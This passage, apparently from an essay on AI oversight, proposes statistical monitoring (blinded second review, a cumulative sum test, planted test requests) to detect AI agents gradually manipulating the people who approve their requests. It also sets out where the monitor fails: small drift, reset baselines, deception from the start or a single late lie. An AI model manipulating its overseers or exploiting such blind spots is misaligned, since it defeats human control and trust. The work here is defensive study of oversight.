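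This is still weak evidence about long cons. Tan and colleagues' data consist of 902 conversations, most of which a language model wrote as variations on 90 originals. A detector trained on such material may partly learn the language model's style. Comparing replies with a scammer's likely next message seems least useful early in a romance scam, when a scammer and an honest admirer would write similar messages.

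Software that learns from examples may also come to miss rare cases. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on sequences in which one category became uncommon. The network then recognised nearly all the common items but only 61 percent of the rare ones, because errors on rare items add little to the total error. Developers can correct for this by giving missed rare cases more weight, but this causes more false alarms.

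It would be worth building a detector that reads months of exchanges between an agent and its overseer, along with a list of the permissions the agent has gained. But the clearest sign of successful manipulation is a change in the overseer's decisions, which an organisation can measure directly.

### Measuring the overseer's decisions

Banks look for fraud in their customers' payments, without needing to read their private messages. An organisation can similarly track what its overseers do. Every change in the table below could also have an innocent cause.

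| Measure | Change that could point to manipulation | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests approved | Rises, especially for risky requests | The system now makes better requests |
| Exceptions to the rules | The overseer waives more checks for this system | The rule is out of date |
| Time spent on each decision | Falls although the cases are no easier | Practice |
| Disagreement with a blinded second review | The overseer approves more requests that the reviewer would refuse | The reviewer lacks background knowledge |

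In a blinded second review, a reviewer who has not dealt with the AI system judges the same case without knowing the first verdict. This is the most informative of the four measures. If the system's requests improve, the overseer and the reviewer should both approve more of them, so their disagreement shouldn't grow. The organisation should choose the cases at random, because an overseer who picks them will send the ones that seem doubtful and leave out those they no longer doubt.

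The reviewer's standards could drift as well. Levari and colleagues detected this kind of drift in students by showing them the same colours early and late in a session. An organisation can do something similar by giving overseers and reviewers some requests from six months ago, with the names and details changed, and checking whether they reach the same verdict as before.

These measures lose their value if managers turn them into targets. An overseer whose bonus depends on spending at least two minutes on each decision will spend two minutes, whether or not they read anything.

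### The cumulative sum test

Weekly figures vary by chance, which makes a slow trend hard to see. Suppose a reviewer re-examines 20 of an overseer's approvals each week and normally disagrees with 10 percent of them. Chance alone gives the weekly disagreement rate a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of about 6.7 percentage points. Investigating only weeks more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means above 30 percent, would catch a sudden collapse in the overseer's judgment but miss a long run of weeks that are all slightly too high.

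The cumulative sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories, adds such weeks together:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k).

Here x(t) is the measurement in week t, in standard deviations above the overseer's normal level. Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary ups and downs from accumulating. The sum S can't fall below zero, because otherwise a negative total from a few good months would hide a later decline. The organisation investigates when S rises above a limit, h.

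If an overseer's disagreement with the reviewer grows by 0.1 standard deviations a week, ignoring chance variation, it takes 30 weeks to reach the three-standard-deviation limit. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the cumulative sum stays at zero for two weeks, reaches 3.2 in week 10 and passes 8 in week 15. In the 20-approvals example, the organisation would find out when disagreement had risen to 20 percent instead of 30.

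Chance variation reduces the cumulative sum's advantage to closer to five weeks than fifteen. A high week on top of the trend often crosses the three-standard-deviation limit early, typically around week 19, while the cumulative sum usually passes 8 a week or two before week 15. The comparison is fair because an overseer who isn't drifting would set off either rule by chance about once in 14 years.

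A lower limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The table shows this for k = 0.25. Its figures are approximate and assume independent, bell-shaped variation from week to week.

| Limit *h* | Alarm in the example, without chance variation | Average time between false alarms for one overseer | For a team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Week 11 | 1.5 years | 1.5 weeks |
| 6 | Week 13 | 5 years | 5 weeks |
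| 8 | Week 15 | 14 years | 15 weeks |
| 10 | Week 17 | 40 years | 41 weeks |

Each step down the table delays the alarm by two weeks and makes false alarms about three times rarer. A team of 50 with a limit of 4 would have to investigate a false alarm every week or two, and people would soon stop taking alarms seriously. An organisation that ran the test on all four measures would get roughly four times as many false alarms. Actual false-alarm rates would also be somewhat higher with only 20 cases a week, because small counts don't follow a bell curve closely.

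The test is slow to detect changes smaller than k. If an overseer's disagreement rises by 0.2 standard deviations and stays there, the allowance of 0.25 more than cancels the rise each week. Only chance variation can then set off an alarm, and on average this takes more than two years. A smaller k would catch the change sooner, but it needs a higher limit to keep false alarms down, which delays the response to faster drift, so the organisation has to decide how small a change is worth detecting.

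The normal level must also stay fixed. If a manager resets the test every ten weeks, treating the overseer's latest behaviour as normal and restarting the sum at zero, the sum in the example never exceeds 3.2, and the drift can go on for years. The best time to set the normal level is soon after the overseer has learned the job, before they have spent long with the system.

Even a well-run test detects only change. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students trusted the model from the first conversation, and an overseer misled in the first week would show no drift afterwards. An overseer whom a system treats honestly for a year and then deceives once would show no drift either. Requiring approval from a second person is a better defence against a single deception like this.

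### What to do after an alarm

Most alarms will be false if manipulation is rare. Suppose a large organisation runs the test with a limit of 8 on 1,000 overseers for a year, and AI systems manipulate 10 of them. The test catches 9 of the 10. About 7 percent of the other 990 overseers also have a false alarm during the year, which makes 69. Only 9 of the 78 alarms, or about 12 percent, are real. (The numbers of overseers and of manipulated overseers, and the share the test catches, are invented.)

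An alarm is therefore a good reason to look more closely but a poor reason to accuse anyone. Suppose a new reviewer then checks a batch of past approvals against independent records, and this confirms 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false ones. About 7 real cases and 3 or 4 false ones remain, so roughly two-thirds of the confirmed alarms are real. The second check improves the odds this much only if it uses evidence other than the weekly figures.

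The last week in which the cumulative sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. The reviewer can compare approvals from before and after that week, and check whether other overseers of the same system changed at the same time. If they all did, a new version of the system or a heavier workload is a likely cause, though the system could also be misleading them all. If only one overseer changed, the reviewer should look at that person's exchanges with the system.

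Meanwhile, a colleague can take over decisions that are hard to reverse, and the overseer can continue the rest of their work. The reviewer should ask the overseer what they think has changed, because the overseer may know of a good reason. The reviewer should also check that answer and the AI system's own explanation against records. The Madoff case suggests that one named person should also have to explain the alarm in writing before closing the review.

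### When growing trust is justified

The most serious objection is that drift may be a sign of learning. An overseer who has checked 2,000 of an agent's requests knows more about the agent than an outside reviewer does, and may be right to approve faster, waive a pointless check or accept requests that look odd to a stranger. If the organisation treats every such change as a sign of manipulation, it will penalise experienced overseers and push them back to checking everything badly.

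The objection is correct about approval rates and speed, which could change in the same way whether the overseer has become wiser or been manipulated. Even when the overseer and the reviewer disagree, the reviewer may simply have missed something. To tell which has happened, the organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer. Some come from independent records, such as a later audit that shows whether a backup described by an agent really existed. It can create others by planting test requests among the overseer's ordinary work.

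Consider a hypothetical example in which an overseer's approvals rise between January and June in one of two ways, while the share of requests that are manipulative stays at 1 percent.

| | Honest requests approved | Manipulative requests caught | All requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 60% | 79.6% |
| June, after learning | 92% | 60% | 91.5% |
| June, after becoming lax | 92% | 38% | 91.7% |

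The overall approval rate is almost the same in both versions of June, so they can be distinguished only by the planted requests. These show that the first overseer has become more skilled (d′ has risen from 1.1 to about 1.7), while the second is as skilled as in January but more willing to approve.

Approving requests more readily could be sensible. If an agent really does make fewer bad requests than it used to, more of the requests refused under the old standard will be honest ones, and a lower standard may do less harm overall. But the organisation should make that decision openly, and separately for each kind of request. A good record at renaming files is a reason to relax the checks on renaming files, but not those on releasing a model or granting a password.

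To reliably detect a fall from 60 to 38 percent, an organisation needs nearly 80 planted manipulative requests in each period. At two a week, one overseer would take about nine months to receive that many, so most organisations will have to combine results from a whole team and may not learn which member has changed. Overseers may also start to assume that any strange request is a test and approve it, thinking that nothing real is at stake, so they need to know that approving a planted request counts as a miss.

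The findings of Lyu and colleagues suggest that if planted manipulative requests are very rare and overseers get feedback on every case, the feedback may teach them to approve more borderline requests. Regular practice sessions in which half the cases are manipulative could counteract this, since people's thresholds in the dot experiments depended on the mix they had seen. An organisation would have to test whether an hour of practice still affects an overseer's threshold a week later.
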